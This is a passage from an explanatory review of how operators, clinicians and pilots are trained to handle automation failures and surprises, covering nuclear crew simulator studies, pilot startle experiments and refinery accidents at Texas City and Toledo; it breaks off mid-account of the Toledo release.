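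According to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, physicians in another trial were trained in using AI, then diagnosed six cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT. Those who received error-free suggestions averaged 84.9 per cent, while those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three cases averaged 73.3 per cent. The training didn't fully protect physicians from the errors, but the trial can't show how much it helped because all of them received it.

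Educators are starting to go beyond general courses. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which medical students attended a lecture on AI's limitations and then did an exercise with a chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends, but doesn't test, simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice, which resemble the Berlin method. A proper test would randomly assign clinicians to receive either that practice or only a warning, then compare how they handled both correct and incorrect advice some months later.

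Such exercises could backfire if trainees never learn which advice was wrong. Vicente et al. (2025) had people classify simulated tissue samples with an AI that was systematically wrong about one type of case. After the AI was removed, they still made more errors on those cases than people who had never used it. The Berlin experimenters avoided this risk by telling students after each unit of training how well they had detected faults.

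### A separate failure for each function

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every automated function and the ways it can fail. For an aid that monitors the vessel, an instructor would need at least four exercises. In one, the alarm stays silent while the level rises. In another, the alarm sounds but the aid identifies the wrong instrument as faulty. In a third, the aid correctly identifies the stuck sensor but recommends lowering the setpoint, which would make the controller open the outlet valve too far. In a fourth, the aid commands the right valve movement and reports success even though the valve has jammed.

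Trainees have to detect the failure in a different way in each exercise, such as by comparing flows or looking at the valve itself. This may explain why practice with one failure doesn't prepare people for another. These differences also make training longer as engineers add functions, which supports Strauch's advice to give operators only the functions they need.

Failures would also have to be much more common in training than at work. The Berlin aid missed two faults in ten, a rate no plant would tolerate. Trainees need to know that failures are rarer at work, or they may leave the course with too little trust in a good aid. An instructor could start with frequent failures so that trainees learn to recognise them, then make them rarer and less predictable.

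All of this applies only when the operator has time to check. In the first experiment reported by Manzey and colleagues, trained students who were shown a correct diagnosis took an average of 21 to 29 seconds after the alarm to issue the right repair order. If an aid carries out its own recommendation within two seconds, even an operator who has practised all of its failures can't stop the first wrong action, though the practice may help them notice it and limit the damage.

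## Nuclear crews in simulated emergencies that procedures did not fit

Unlike the students in the laboratory experiments, who worked alone on plants they had known for a few hours, nuclear operators work in crews, know their plant well and have detailed emergency operating procedures. If those procedures are good enough, training might only need to teach crews to follow them correctly. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) examined this idea in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* by giving licensed crews emergencies that their procedures only partly covered.

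The sessions took place on two plants' training simulators during normal refresher training. Up to 11 crews from each plant took part, some currently on shift and others made up of office staff who kept their licences. Each plant ran its own version of two emergencies, a leak between two systems and a loss of the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor. The researchers searched the 38 usable video recordings for crew actions that no procedure step had called for, such as checking an extra gauge or deliberately skipping a step.

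### One leak, two sets of symptoms

A pressurised-water reactor keeps its coolant at very high pressure. The system that removes leftover heat after a shutdown has pipes built for much lower pressure, and closed valves separate the two. In the leak scenario, those valves let coolant through.

Pressure rose in the low-pressure system until its relief valve opened and sent radioactive water to a tank inside the containment building. The tank filled and burst, which set off radiation alarms in containment. Meanwhile, the reactor was losing coolant, and it tripped. Later, a pipe in the low-pressure system broke in the auxiliary building, outside containment, and set off radiation alarms there too.

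Radiation in containment and falling coolant pressure are the usual signs of an ordinary leak inside containment, so the emergency procedures led crews to the instructions for that kind of leak. The first plant also had a procedure for leaks between systems, which listed the valves to close, in order, but no step led crews to it. Crews eventually reached a step to identify and isolate the leak, but it gave no guidance on how. They had to work out for themselves that a single leak could cause radiation in both buildings, which system the water was passing through, and which valve might stop it.

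The best clue was an alarm for high pressure in the low-pressure system. It sounded among many others shortly before the reactor trip, and only five of the 11 crews registered it. In a sixth crew, someone called it out but nobody followed it up, and the whole crew said in the debriefing that they had been unaware of it. The five crews that registered the alarm all checked that system's gauges, and four of them identified the problem early. Of the six crews that missed the alarm, four learned of the problem only when an instructor, playing an operator in the auxiliary building, telephoned to tell them about it or give them a strong hint.

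The remaining two crews got no call. One of them still traced the problem. About half an hour after the trip, its members spread out the plant drawings and listed everything that could feed the burst tank. They suspected the seals on the reactor coolant pumps and closed the valves on that line, but the leak continued. The crew leader then asked which alarms had come in first. The printout showed the alarm they had missed, and a colleague suggested that coolant was flowing backwards through some check valves, which are meant to allow flow in only one direction. The crew was seeking a manager's approval to close another valve when the session ended, 47 minutes after the trip. The other crew never traced the problem and concluded that there were two separate leaks.

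This crew reasoned well without the alarm, but in a real plant it might have been too late. Roth and colleagues point out that a crew has a chance of isolating the leak only until the low-pressure pipe breaks, and the pipe had already broken by the time crews reached the relevant step. The crews that noticed the alarm had a much better chance of isolating the leak in time.

At the second plant, a procedure step did lead to the right instructions, but only if there was radiation in the auxiliary building. In this version, the radiation usually appeared after crews had passed that step, and only one of nine crews met the condition in time. Five crews still realised early that this was not an ordinary leak, because the reactor was losing coolant fast but pressure and humidity in containment had hardly risen. To notice this, crews needed to know what an ordinary leak would have done, since an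 alarm can't easily signal that a symptom is missing.

### When crews overrode the procedure

Crews needed to understand the plant even to follow steps that looked routine. One step required them to check whether pressure in the steam generators was "stable or increasing". It was falling, so a literal answer would have sent them back to the start of the procedure. But the step was meant to detect a broken steam or feedwater line, and the crews knew that their own actions were cooling the plant and lowering the pressure. Five of the six crews in this position at the first plant treated the pressure as stable and continued, as their training allowed.

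One crew got caught in a loop between two procedures. With the pumps running, coolant pressure rose slightly, which led the crew to a procedure for turning most of the pumps off. The pressure then fell, which led them back to the original procedure and to turning the pumps on again. The crew's technical adviser saw that they would never reach the instructions for cooling the plant and suggested leaving the pumps off on the next pass. An expert on the procedures later proposed a better way out, but it also required departing from their literal wording.

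In the loss-of-feedwater scenario, crews had to open and then close a relief valve on the pressuriser, the vessel that controls coolant pressure. The valve then leaked, although its indicator showed it as closed. At first the falling pressure seemed to result from the cooling the crew had started. Later the water level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure kept falling, which suggested that steam was escaping from the top.

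At the first plant, five of eight crews worked this out. One did so about five minutes after noticing the rising level, and closed a backup valve before the tank collecting the steam could burst. Another crew noticed the same symptoms but treated them as separate problems, and the tank burst.

A note in the procedure also allowed crews to start emergency injection of water into the reactor if conditions degraded. Six crews at this plant discussed injection. Five decided against it, four of them because they could find no instruction to start. In the debriefing, six of the eight crews said they had believed they must wait for an explicit criterion. Injection could delay the return of feedwater, which was a reason to hesitate, but few crews weighed this. Training that stresses strict compliance may have left these operators thinking they had less discretion than the procedure gave them.

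Crews at the second plant restored feedwater and then had to return to a procedure that included closing the valves the water was now flowing through. All eight crews that reached this step skipped it, which was clearly right. A later step was to start emergency injection if coolant pressure was low. All seven crews that reached that step decided against injection because they thought only their own cooling had lowered the pressure. Five were right, but the other two still had a leaking relief valve.

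Using judgement instead of following that step literally was therefore right for five crews and wrong for two. The two that were wrong had a plausible explanation that no alarm contradicted. One of them started injection later, when it met a different written criterion, so the procedure was a useful check on its mistaken diagnosis.

### How many crews succeeded

| Scenario | Crews | What they found |
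|---|---|---|
| Leak between systems, first plant | 11 | 8 found a single explanation for the symptoms, 2 assumed two separate leaks, 1 had only a vague idea |
| Leak between systems, second plant | 9 | All found the first leak; 5 traced a second leak to its source, one of them after an instructor told them |
| Loss of feedwater, first plant | 8 | 5 identified the leak from the pressuriser |
| Loss of feedwater, second plant | 10 | 5 suspected the leaking valve, 2 missed it, 3 had closed the backup valve before a leak could develop |

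Roth and colleagues estimate that about 10 per cent of crews had difficulty, because roughly one crew in each scenario failed to find the problem and respond properly. Under a stricter standard, which requires a correct explanation of the fault, between about a quarter and just under half of the crews that faced it failed in each scenario. Roth and colleagues say the procedures would eventually have led every crew to actions that prevented severe core damage, but only after conditions had become considerably worse.

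Roth and colleagues conclude that crews still need to diagnose faults and judge their response, even with detailed procedures. They also discuss two other readings of the results. One is that the procedures were deficient and should be rewritten. This was partly done when later guidelines added the missing link to the procedure for leaks between systems. The other is that procedures are meant only to keep the core safe, not to give the best response to each fault, so the crews' diagnosis was optional. Roth and colleagues accept that their data can't settle which reading is right, and support their own with evidence from real incidents involving several unforeseen faults.

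Because the researchers deliberately chose scenarios that the procedures didn't fully cover, it was expected that crews would need judgement, and the study can't show how often such situations arise at work. It also didn't compare different kinds of training, so it is unclear whether the successful crews were better trained, more experienced or luckier. The sessions also varied, since only some crews got a helpful telephone call. The study better supports the finding that experienced crews with the same procedures and simulator differed widely in whether they connected the symptoms.

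### Predicting which tasks crews will fail

Companies and regulators need to estimate the probability of such failures before they happen. In human reliability analysis (HRA), analysts assess a task's time limit, procedures, displays and other conditions, then convert the assessment into a probability of failure. Two large projects tested these predictions against real crews. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues) covers the part of the international project that simulated steam generator tube ruptures with crews at the Halden research simulator in Norway. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes the results of the US project, which used a plant's own training simulator.

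Crews normally recognise a ruptured tube quickly, because radiation alarms sound on the steam side and the level rises in one steam generator. In the US project, all three crews that ran this basic version of the scenario met the researchers' criterion for success.

A steam generator tube rupture is much harder to recognise during another emergency. If a plant has just lost its feedwater and the crew is restoring it, they may attribute a rising water level in the steam generator to their own work. If little steam is flowing, the radiation monitors may show little as well. When a tube rupture followed a loss of feedwater, three of four crews failed the last assessed action, which was to bring the ruptured steam generator under control. All four had succeeded at an earlier, fairly difficult action in the same scenario, so general weakness does not fully explain the failures. In another scenario,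 which cut off cooling and seal water to the reactor coolant pumps, all four crews failed.

"Failed" here means that a crew missed a defined limit, for example by not completing an action within a set time or before a certain event. Some limits were stricter than those in ordinary risk studies, so these figures are not accident rates.

Nine teams of analysts made predictions for the US project. They visited the plant, watched a crew train and interviewed the training staff. Most ranked the actions correctly by difficulty, and teams using the same method usually produced probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. But many underestimated the hardest action, partly because they hadn't studied how the scenario would unfold or had misinterpreted what plant staff told them. Liao and colleagues add that analysts tend to consider the difficulty of the initial diagnosis but overlook the thinking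 needed to carry out the procedure afterwards. The crews who were stuck in a loop or puzzling over "stable or increasing" were doing that kind of thinking.

### What a few crews can show

With so few runs, chance could explain much of the difference. Even if 63 per cent of all crews would fail the plain tube rupture, three crews in a row would succeed about one time in 20. If the plain and complicated versions were equally hard and three of the seven runs failed, all three failures would fall in the complicated version about one time in nine. The difference is believable mainly because there is a clear reason for it.

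Simulators are even less suited to proving that failures are rare. Researchers would need about 300 runs without a failure to show with reasonable confidence that crews fail less than one time in 100, which is the lowest failure rate HSE lets a company assume. A plant with six crews would have to put each crew through the same fault 50 times, and the crews would be thoroughly practised at handling it long before the end.

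Boring, Whaley and colleagues (2007) note in *Capturing Control Room Simulator Data with the HERA Database* that reports of real events concentrate on actions known to have contributed to the outcome and seldom record what people did well. In a simulator study, researchers can record every action and conversation, including successful ones, and can give several crews the same fault. They have to plan what to record, because the logs from ordinary training sessions don't capture all the conditions that affected the crew.

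The crews expected something to go wrong, as they would in ordinary simulator sessions. Instructors had told those in Roth and colleagues' study that the research was about diagnosing and responding to challenging emergencies. The failure rates may therefore understate how often crews would fail to detect a fault in a real plant. Expecting a fault helped less with the later reasoning, because knowing that there is a fault doesn't reveal where it is.

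### Training crews to diagnose

Roth and colleagues suggest that training should explicitly address diagnosis and planning. Operators need the same knowledge that the adviser needed to get his crew out of the loop. They need an accurate mental model of how the plant's systems affect one another, and they need to understand the plant's safety goals and the different ways to achieve them. They should also know what each step in a procedure is for and how one procedure leads to another, as well as how to carry out the steps.

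*Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making* (Mumaw, Swatzler and colleagues, 1994) examines how to teach such skills, mainly for severe accidents, in which the core overheats beyond what the plant's designers allowed for, instruments become less reliable and written guidance is less detailed. It divides the operator's thinking into six processes: monitoring, interpreting the plant's state, working out the consequences, planning, acting and using feedback. It also reviews 19 training techniques, covering areas including knowledge of the plant, strategies and goals, managing mental workload, and teamwork.

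Five features recurred in the techniques they thought effective. The course describes how a skilled person performs the task, and trainees use that description to judge their own or other people's performance. Trainees learn while doing the task, with enough support to eventually take on all of it, and the instructor keeps the mental workload manageable throughout.

For the leak between systems, an instructor might begin by pausing the simulator when the tank bursts and asking the crew to list everything that could have filled it. The crew would then predict what each gauge should show under each explanation, look at the gauges, and compare their reasoning with an expert's. In later sessions the instructor would stop pausing, and the crew would have to reason through the problem while following the emergency procedures. The final session should use a different leak, because otherwise the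 crew may only have learned the answer to this one.

Mumaw and colleagues based their recommendations on general research into learning and an analysis of the job. They did not design a complete course or try one out on operators. The 1977 experiment in which diagnostic rules helped trainees with new faults gives some reason to expect such training to work, but it did not involve experienced crews using a full set of procedures to cool a reactor.

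### The size of the crew

In Roth and colleagues' study, crews that diagnosed the problem successfully often did so as a group. Three crews at the first plant began with an implausible explanation of the leak and later replaced it with a better one, proposed each time by a different person. At the second plant, one operator noticed that the tank had burst but never told the crew leader, and that crew was slow to find the problem.

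Extra people also let a crew do two jobs at once. Some crews split up, with one group hunting for the leak while the other continued with the procedures. These crews reached the instructions for cooling and depressurising the plant an average of 33 minutes after the reactor trip, compared with 52 minutes for crews that alternated between the two jobs. The comparison covers only 16 runs, and crews chose their own way of working, so the faster ones may have been better in other ways too. Splitting up also requires the two groups to keep talking. In one crew, the group hunting for the leak had shut off cooling water that the other group needed for its next step, and they resolved the conflict only because they had told each other what they were doing.

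If a more automated plant needs fewer routine actions, its owner may want a smaller crew. In *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors*, Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau (2000) tested the effect of crew size with eight crews from the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland. Four worked in a simulated conventional plant and four in a simulated advanced one, whose passive safety systems relied on natural forces such as gravity more than on pumps. The researchers compared a crew of the size US rules require with a smaller one in five emergencies, including a tube rupture combined with a fire and a leak between systems that also caused instruments to fail. They measured performance, workload, teamwork and awareness of the plant's state.

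Crew size and plant type both affected performance, as did the combination of the two, so the right number of operators can't be determined without considering the plant. It is hard to separate the effect of the plant's design from differences between the crews, because each type of plant had different crews, and only four of them. The two groups also worked in different control rooms. A company that wants to reduce its crews should test the smaller crew on its own plant, and include a fault that requires some operators to investigate while the others keep the plant safe.

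## Airline pilots tested with unexpected failures

The nuclear crews knew that each simulator session would contain an emergency, so it is hard to tell from their results how people respond to unexpected failures. Researchers have studied this most closely in airline pilots, who spend much of their working time supervising automation, take over when it fails, and train regularly in simulators. Researchers have also misled pilots about what a session would contain, which helps separate the effect of surprise from the difficulty of the fault itself.

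An unexpected failure can cause startle, surprise or both. *Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines startle as an uncontrollable bodily reaction to a sudden, intense event, including a muscle reflex and a faster heartbeat. Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they observe. Thunder in a forecast storm may startle a pilot without surprising them. An operator who notices that a level trace has gone flat may be surprised but is unlikely to be startled.

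### The same emergency with and without warning

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news article, describes a 2013 experiment in which NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested whether emergency training prepares pilots for real emergencies. Eighteen Boeing 747 pilots faced three emergencies that airlines must cover in training: a stall, in which the wings lose lift; a sudden change of wind near the ground; and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the emergencies both in the familiar training form and without warning.

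The pilots responded appropriately, and much like one another, when the emergencies came in the familiar form. Their responses were slower, less appropriate and much more varied when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. The pilots had practised these faults, so a pilot can pass a test on a fault and still handle it badly when it comes at an unfamiliar moment.

In their 2017 paper, *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues pointed out that the earlier experiment had not reported checking whether the pilots were surprised. In their own experiment, 20 airline pilots first learned the recovery procedure and practised on eight upsets, four of them stalls. Each pilot then flew the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not, and half of them had the unexpected stall first.

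The researchers told pilots that the expected stall would happen when they crossed a landmark. For the surprise stall, they pretended the session had moved on to illusions of motion. Just before the landmark, they asked the pilot to rate any sickness on a scale beside the throttles. While the pilot looked away from the instruments, a simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

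| Recovery step | Pilots who met the standard, expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Gave priority to lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose enough and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

When surprised, 14 pilots met fewer of the standards and none met more. Pilots took an average of 4.1 seconds to respond, compared with 2.0 seconds when they expected the stall. Some of that delay probably came from looking away. The distraction may also have affected the order of their actions, because a pilot who starts late is more likely to have to correct a dropping wing as well. The experiment therefore measured surprise and distraction together, although pilots said the distraction was realistic.

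All 20 pilots recovered safely, losing about 1,700 feet on average in the surprise stall and 1,500 in the expected one. Many had not fully mastered the procedure, since half did not lower the nose enough even when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues accept that thorough training might make the skill resistant to surprise.

### Predictable practice and varied practice

Another simulator experiment, published in 2018, tested whether a different kind of practice would help. Twenty airline pilots flew a model of a light twin-propeller aircraft, which few of them knew well. When one engine fails, the other pushes the aircraft off course, and the pilot corrects with the rudder and the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft. Below about 80 knots, these controls can't fully counter the working engine at high power, so the pilot has to fly faster or reduce that engine's power.

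Each pilot flew 14 practice runs, lasting about half an hour in total. Six were take-offs with an engine failure, four were low passes over the runway with a jammed rudder, and four were low passes with an engine failure. Ten pilots practised with predictable failures. The researchers told them what would fail and how to respond, then had them repeat each type of failure several times in a row. The other ten knew only that something would fail, and got an explanation after the first of each pair of runs. For this group, the researchers alternated the types of failure and varied details such as timing, wind and which engine failed.

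In the main test, one engine slowly lost power during take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised engine and rudder failures separately, but not together, and had not practised landing with either. A second test used an unrelated fault, an airspeed indicator that read one knot lower every second.

| Measure | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
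| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 56% | 19% |
| Part of the final stage flown with unequal throttles | 18% | 46% |
| Time to name the engine failure | 20.5 seconds | 22.0 seconds |
| Time to name the rudder failure | 24.1 seconds | 10.9 seconds |
| Time to name the unrelated airspeed fault | 136 seconds | 118 seconds |

Four of the pilots whose practice was predictable lost control in the air, and four landed off the runway. Three pilots in this group added power when the ailerons stopped working, which made the problem worse. The differences in landings and throttle use were statistically reliable, but those in recognition time were not. Only 12 of the 20 pilots named the rudder failure, so the apparent advantage on that failure may be due to chance.

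Varied practice therefore helped pilots manage the failure but did not clearly help them recognise it sooner. They found the events easier to understand and less surprising, but not reliably less startling. With the unrelated airspeed fault, the groups did not differ reliably in recognition time, surprise, startle or understanding. The groups' manual flying was also similar before and after practice.

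These results are the best evidence so far that training can prepare people for a novel fault, at least one that shares a principle with the faults they practised. The pilots seem to have learned how thrust and speed affect control and applied this to a new combination of failures. There is no good evidence that they got better at handling unexpected faults in general. Similarly, an instructor who varies which level sensor sticks, and when, might prepare operators for a stuck sensor on another vessel but not for a failing pump.

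The researchers tested the pilots in the same session as the practice, so we do not know whether the benefit would last until the next refresher course. They also changed several features of the practice at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Three pilots in the varied group had briefly lost aileron control during practice, which may have taught them a useful lesson, but the difference in landings remained reliable when the researchers excluded those pilots.

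### A procedure for calming down

Instead of rehearsing more failures, an airline could teach a routine for any surprising event. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested a procedure called COOL:

- Calm down: take a deep breath, sit upright and relax the shoulders and hands.
- Observe: call out basic readings such as speed, altitude and bank angle before trying to explain the problem.
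- Outline: say what the problem seems to be, or describe the aircraft's behaviour if the cause is unclear.
- Lead: make a plan and carry it out.

Twelve airline pilots learned COOL and practised it on a set of failures, and 12 others practised on the same failures without it. The researchers told the first group that urgent actions to control the aircraft always came before COOL. Each pilot then flew alone through four scenarios: a wing flap that failed to extend, cargo that slid towards the tail, a false stall warning after a bird strike, and a faulty airspeed indicator. The table shows the average share of the researchers' criteria that pilots met.

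| Part of the task | With COOL | Without COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Identifying the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

Pilots who used COOL made better decisions once the immediate danger had passed. After the cargo moved, five of the 11 COOL pilots who were scored on this point flew higher to give themselves more room, compared with one of 11 without COOL. Nobody in either group worked out that the cargo had moved. Pilots could make a better plan without a correct diagnosis, which is also the idea behind symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants.

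The procedure also distracted pilots from flying. When the flap failed, all 12 pilots without COOL stopped the aircraft from banking too far, but only eight of the 12 with it did. When the cargo moved, ten pilots with COOL let the nose rise too far. Of the eight of these with usable recordings, five began calling out readings before they brought the nose back down. One took a deep breath and began calling out readings while the aircraft was stalling.

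Pilots generally rated the procedure as useful, so a satisfaction survey would have missed its main drawback. Landman and colleagues suggest adding "fly" as a first step and practising when to begin the procedure. Some pilots thought it would suit cruising flight better, when they usually have more time. Others wanted to call out fewer readings, or wanted only the pilot who wasn't flying to do the observing.

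### Which flying skills fade

Even a well-timed pause helps only if pilots still know how to check their instruments and work out what is wrong. In 2014, researchers tested these skills in 16 pilots who flew highly automated Boeing 747s for US airlines. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

With the autopilot off, the pilots mostly followed their assigned course, altitude and speed well, though less well in the busy climb after an abandoned landing. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles. Without the computer that plans and tracks the route, seven of the 16 misidentified the point for abandoning the approach, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and climb-out without a navigation error.

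The researchers also made instruments fail and switched off the warnings that would normally have identified the failure.

| Pilots who | Faulty altimeter | Faulty heading indicator | Faulty airspeed readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Identified the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left the assigned height or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

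Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not check further or act in time to prevent the consequences. The airspeed fault, the kind of failure that began the Air France 447 accident in 2009, was especially hard because every airspeed display was wrong. Half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times before they resolved the problem.

Bainbridge expected operators to lose manual skill when they stopped using it. These pilots seem to have kept most of theirs, perhaps because 11 of the 16 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off. None practised the older method of navigation. The pattern fits laboratory findings that skills involving decisions fade more than physical ones. But the experimenters tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much anyone had forgotten.

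Every couple of minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight made more navigation errors and triggered more stall warnings during the airspeed failure. Daydreaming might weaken these skills over time, or less capable pilots might daydream more. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in refresher training did no better than the others. The researchers suggest that this practice may cover only a few familiar failures, a weakness that varied practice is meant to address.

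### What regulators require

US airlines have had to train pilots to prevent and recover from upsets since March 2019. An upset is a flight condition outside the normal range, such as a bank angle of more than 45 degrees. Under eCFR's *Pilots*, an airline pilot must practise upset recovery, full-stall recovery, slow flight and flying with unreliable airspeed readings every 24 months. The training normally takes place in an advanced simulator.

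The regulation doesn't require any of these events to be a surprise. An airline could apparently comply by announcing each stall in advance, as in the easier half of the 2017 experiment. Aviation authorities recommend including surprise, and the FAA lists the 2013 experiment among its references, but its guidance is not legally binding. The FAA also advises airlines to continue upset training until pilots are proficient, but not to include it in formal proficiency checks. Pilots may learn more freely when their jobs are not at risk, but the regulator then gets less evidence of how well each pilot copes.

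Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, includes surprise, startle and resilience among the human factors that upset training should address. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC1 ORO.FC.220&230* calls for upset-prevention training at least every 12 months, with all the elements covered within three years. Its companion document, *GM3 ORO.FC.220&230*, says crews should understand how far simulators can reproduce the physical and psychological aspects of an upset.

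A requirement for surprise would also be hard to enforce. Pilots who know that every refresher session includes a surprise stall will soon expect one. An airline would have to keep changing the timing and type of failure, and sometimes include nothing unusual.

### From the cockpit to the control room

Control-room events often develop more slowly than a stall, which could make surprise less harmful. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* (Peng, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared urgent and less urgent failures in two experiments with 27 and 25 trainee pilots. In the first, trainees strayed further from their assigned heading, altitude and speed after a stall than after a 30-second instrument failure. In the second, an engine failure impaired trainees' flying, while a minor instrument failure had little effect.

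However, a stall or engine failure changes an aircraft's speed and height whatever the pilot does, so some of the difference came from the event itself. The minor fault in the first experiment also corrected itself after 30 seconds, which a stuck level sensor would not do.

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate startle from surprise in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. Twenty-six pilots flew eight scenarios while listening to numbers and pressing a button once for odd and twice for even. They responded about 0.05 seconds more slowly for each extra point of startle on a five-point scale. Surprise had no reliable effect after the researchers allowed for startle and for differences between scenarios and pilots.

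Even the difference between the bottom and top of the startle scale would therefore correspond to a delay of only about 0.2 seconds, which hardly matters to a chemical plant operator who has ten minutes to respond. But sorting numbers into odd and even doesn't measure how long people take to give up a wrong explanation, and surprise is more likely to cause that kind of delay in a control room. Chen and colleagues also suggest that their events may have been too simple to require much rethinking.

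In the 2018 airspeed test, pilots took around two minutes to identify a slowly worsening fault, although they could compare the reading with the aircraft's angle, climb rate and response to the controls. A plant operator may have hundreds of readings to consider, several of which may change for the same reason. The operator may have more time, but also has more possible explanations to rule out.

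Several lessons from airline pilots probably apply to industrial operators. A company should not assume that operators who handle a fault well in a predictable training session will do as well when it occurs unexpectedly on a quiet night. Nuclear crews already train without being told the details of each failure, so they may be better prepared for surprise than pilots who know exactly what is coming.

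Varied practice is also worth trying in plants, though it would take more simulator time. The pilots' 14 runs all covered one set of relationships between engine power, speed and control. A refinery has many such sets, and its instructors would have to choose which to cover. They could start with relationships that apply to much of the plant, such as the balance between what enters a vessel and what leaves it. A fair test would compare varied and predictable practice on the same principle, then introduce a related fault some months later in an apparently routine session.

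Pausing to observe may be easier to justify in a control room than in a cockpit, because operators seldom have to act within seconds, as pilots do in a stall. Some plant faults still need immediate action, so the pause should come after any urgent step to make the process safe. Crews could also divide the work, with one person keeping the plant steady while another reads out the main measurements, much as some of the pilots suggested.

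## What accident investigations say about training

Experimenters can only test the faults they think of, and everyone in a simulator knows that nobody will get hurt. Accident investigators study failures that nobody planned, often reconstructing them minute by minute from plant computer records, flight recorders and interviews. The six accidents below are ordered roughly by how much time the supervisors had to respond, from most to least.

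| Accident | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo refinery, 2022 | A leak forces one unit to shut down | Vapour ignites | Nearly 11 hours, the last 65 minutes critical |
| Texas City refinery, 2005 | Start-up resumes with a tower's outlet closed | Liquid spills over the top | 3 hours 23 minutes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A relief valve sticks open | The core starts to lose its water cover | About 2 hours |
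| Air France 447, 2009 | The autopilot disconnects | The aircraft hits the sea | 4 minutes 23 seconds |
| Patriot battery, 2003 | A computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile | The crew fires | About 1 minute |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | The first large group of generators disconnects | Spain loses its lines to France and Morocco | 24 seconds |

### Texas City: a reading that matched experience

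On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a 170-foot tower that separates lighter from heavier liquids. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) describes what happened in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The tower's level sensor covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, and the night crew had filled the tower past the top of that span. One high-level alarm went off and stayed on, but a second, separate alarm failed. The written procedure called for an automatic controller to hold the level in the middle of the sensor's range. Operators routinely kept it higher to avoid losing the flow from the bottom, which would shut down the furnace that heated the tower.

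At 9:51 a.m. the day operator restarted the feed with the outlet valve closed, apparently because of a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full. Over the next three hours the liquid rose to 158 feet, while the level reading incorrectly fell from 97 to 78 per cent. The operator thought the falling reading was normal, because the level had dropped in earlier start-ups as the tower warmed.

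Comparing the flows would have exposed the error, even with faulty instruments. The computer showed about 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving, although the true outflow was close to zero. By the displayed figures, the tower was gaining more than 650 barrels an hour. But the two flows appeared on different screens, no display subtracted one from the other, and BP had not taught its operators to do so.

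The operator began opening the outlet at 12:42 p.m., and by 1:02 liquid was leaving as fast as it entered. Draining the tower at that point temporarily made things worse, because the hot liquid from the bottom passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. The contents of the tower expanded and spilled over the top at 1:14. The explosion six minutes later killed 15 people and injured 180.

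The CSB concluded that inadequate training contributed to the accident. Operators had learned mostly on the job, which covered start-ups only if one occurred during their training. They also had computer tutorials and a two-day troubleshooting course, which left out the consequences of overfilling a tower. The unit had no simulator, although BP's chemical plant next door used them. Between 1998 and 2004, BP halved the training department's budget and cut its staff from 28 to eight.

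The operator had also worked 29 twelve-hour days in a row. He was running three units from one desk, a job that BP's own assessment put at 10.5 hours of work per shift when nothing was starting up. There was no automatic trip to stop the feed if the level got too high. Better training might well have prevented this accident, because the operator needed only to subtract one number from another and had hours to do it. But an exhausted person may not think to do that, and a high-level trip would have stopped the feed regardless.

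### Toledo: a routine job with a different liquid

BP had another overflow 17 years later, at a refinery it operated near Toledo, Ohio. On 20 September 2022 a leak forced one unit to shut down just before 8 a.m., and the crude oil tower that supplied it stayed unstable for the rest of the day. In *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the CSB counted 3,712 alarms at one operating desk in 12 hours. More than ten alarms in ten minutes are too many for one person to handle, according to a common industry guideline.

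At 5:41 p.m. an operator opened a valve to move excess naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, out of one drum. The section that received it was bypassed, so the naphtha overflowed into a second drum that normally held only fuel gas. That drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10, among 55 alarms in seven minutes. About six minutes later, the control room told the field operators to drain the drum as fast as they could.

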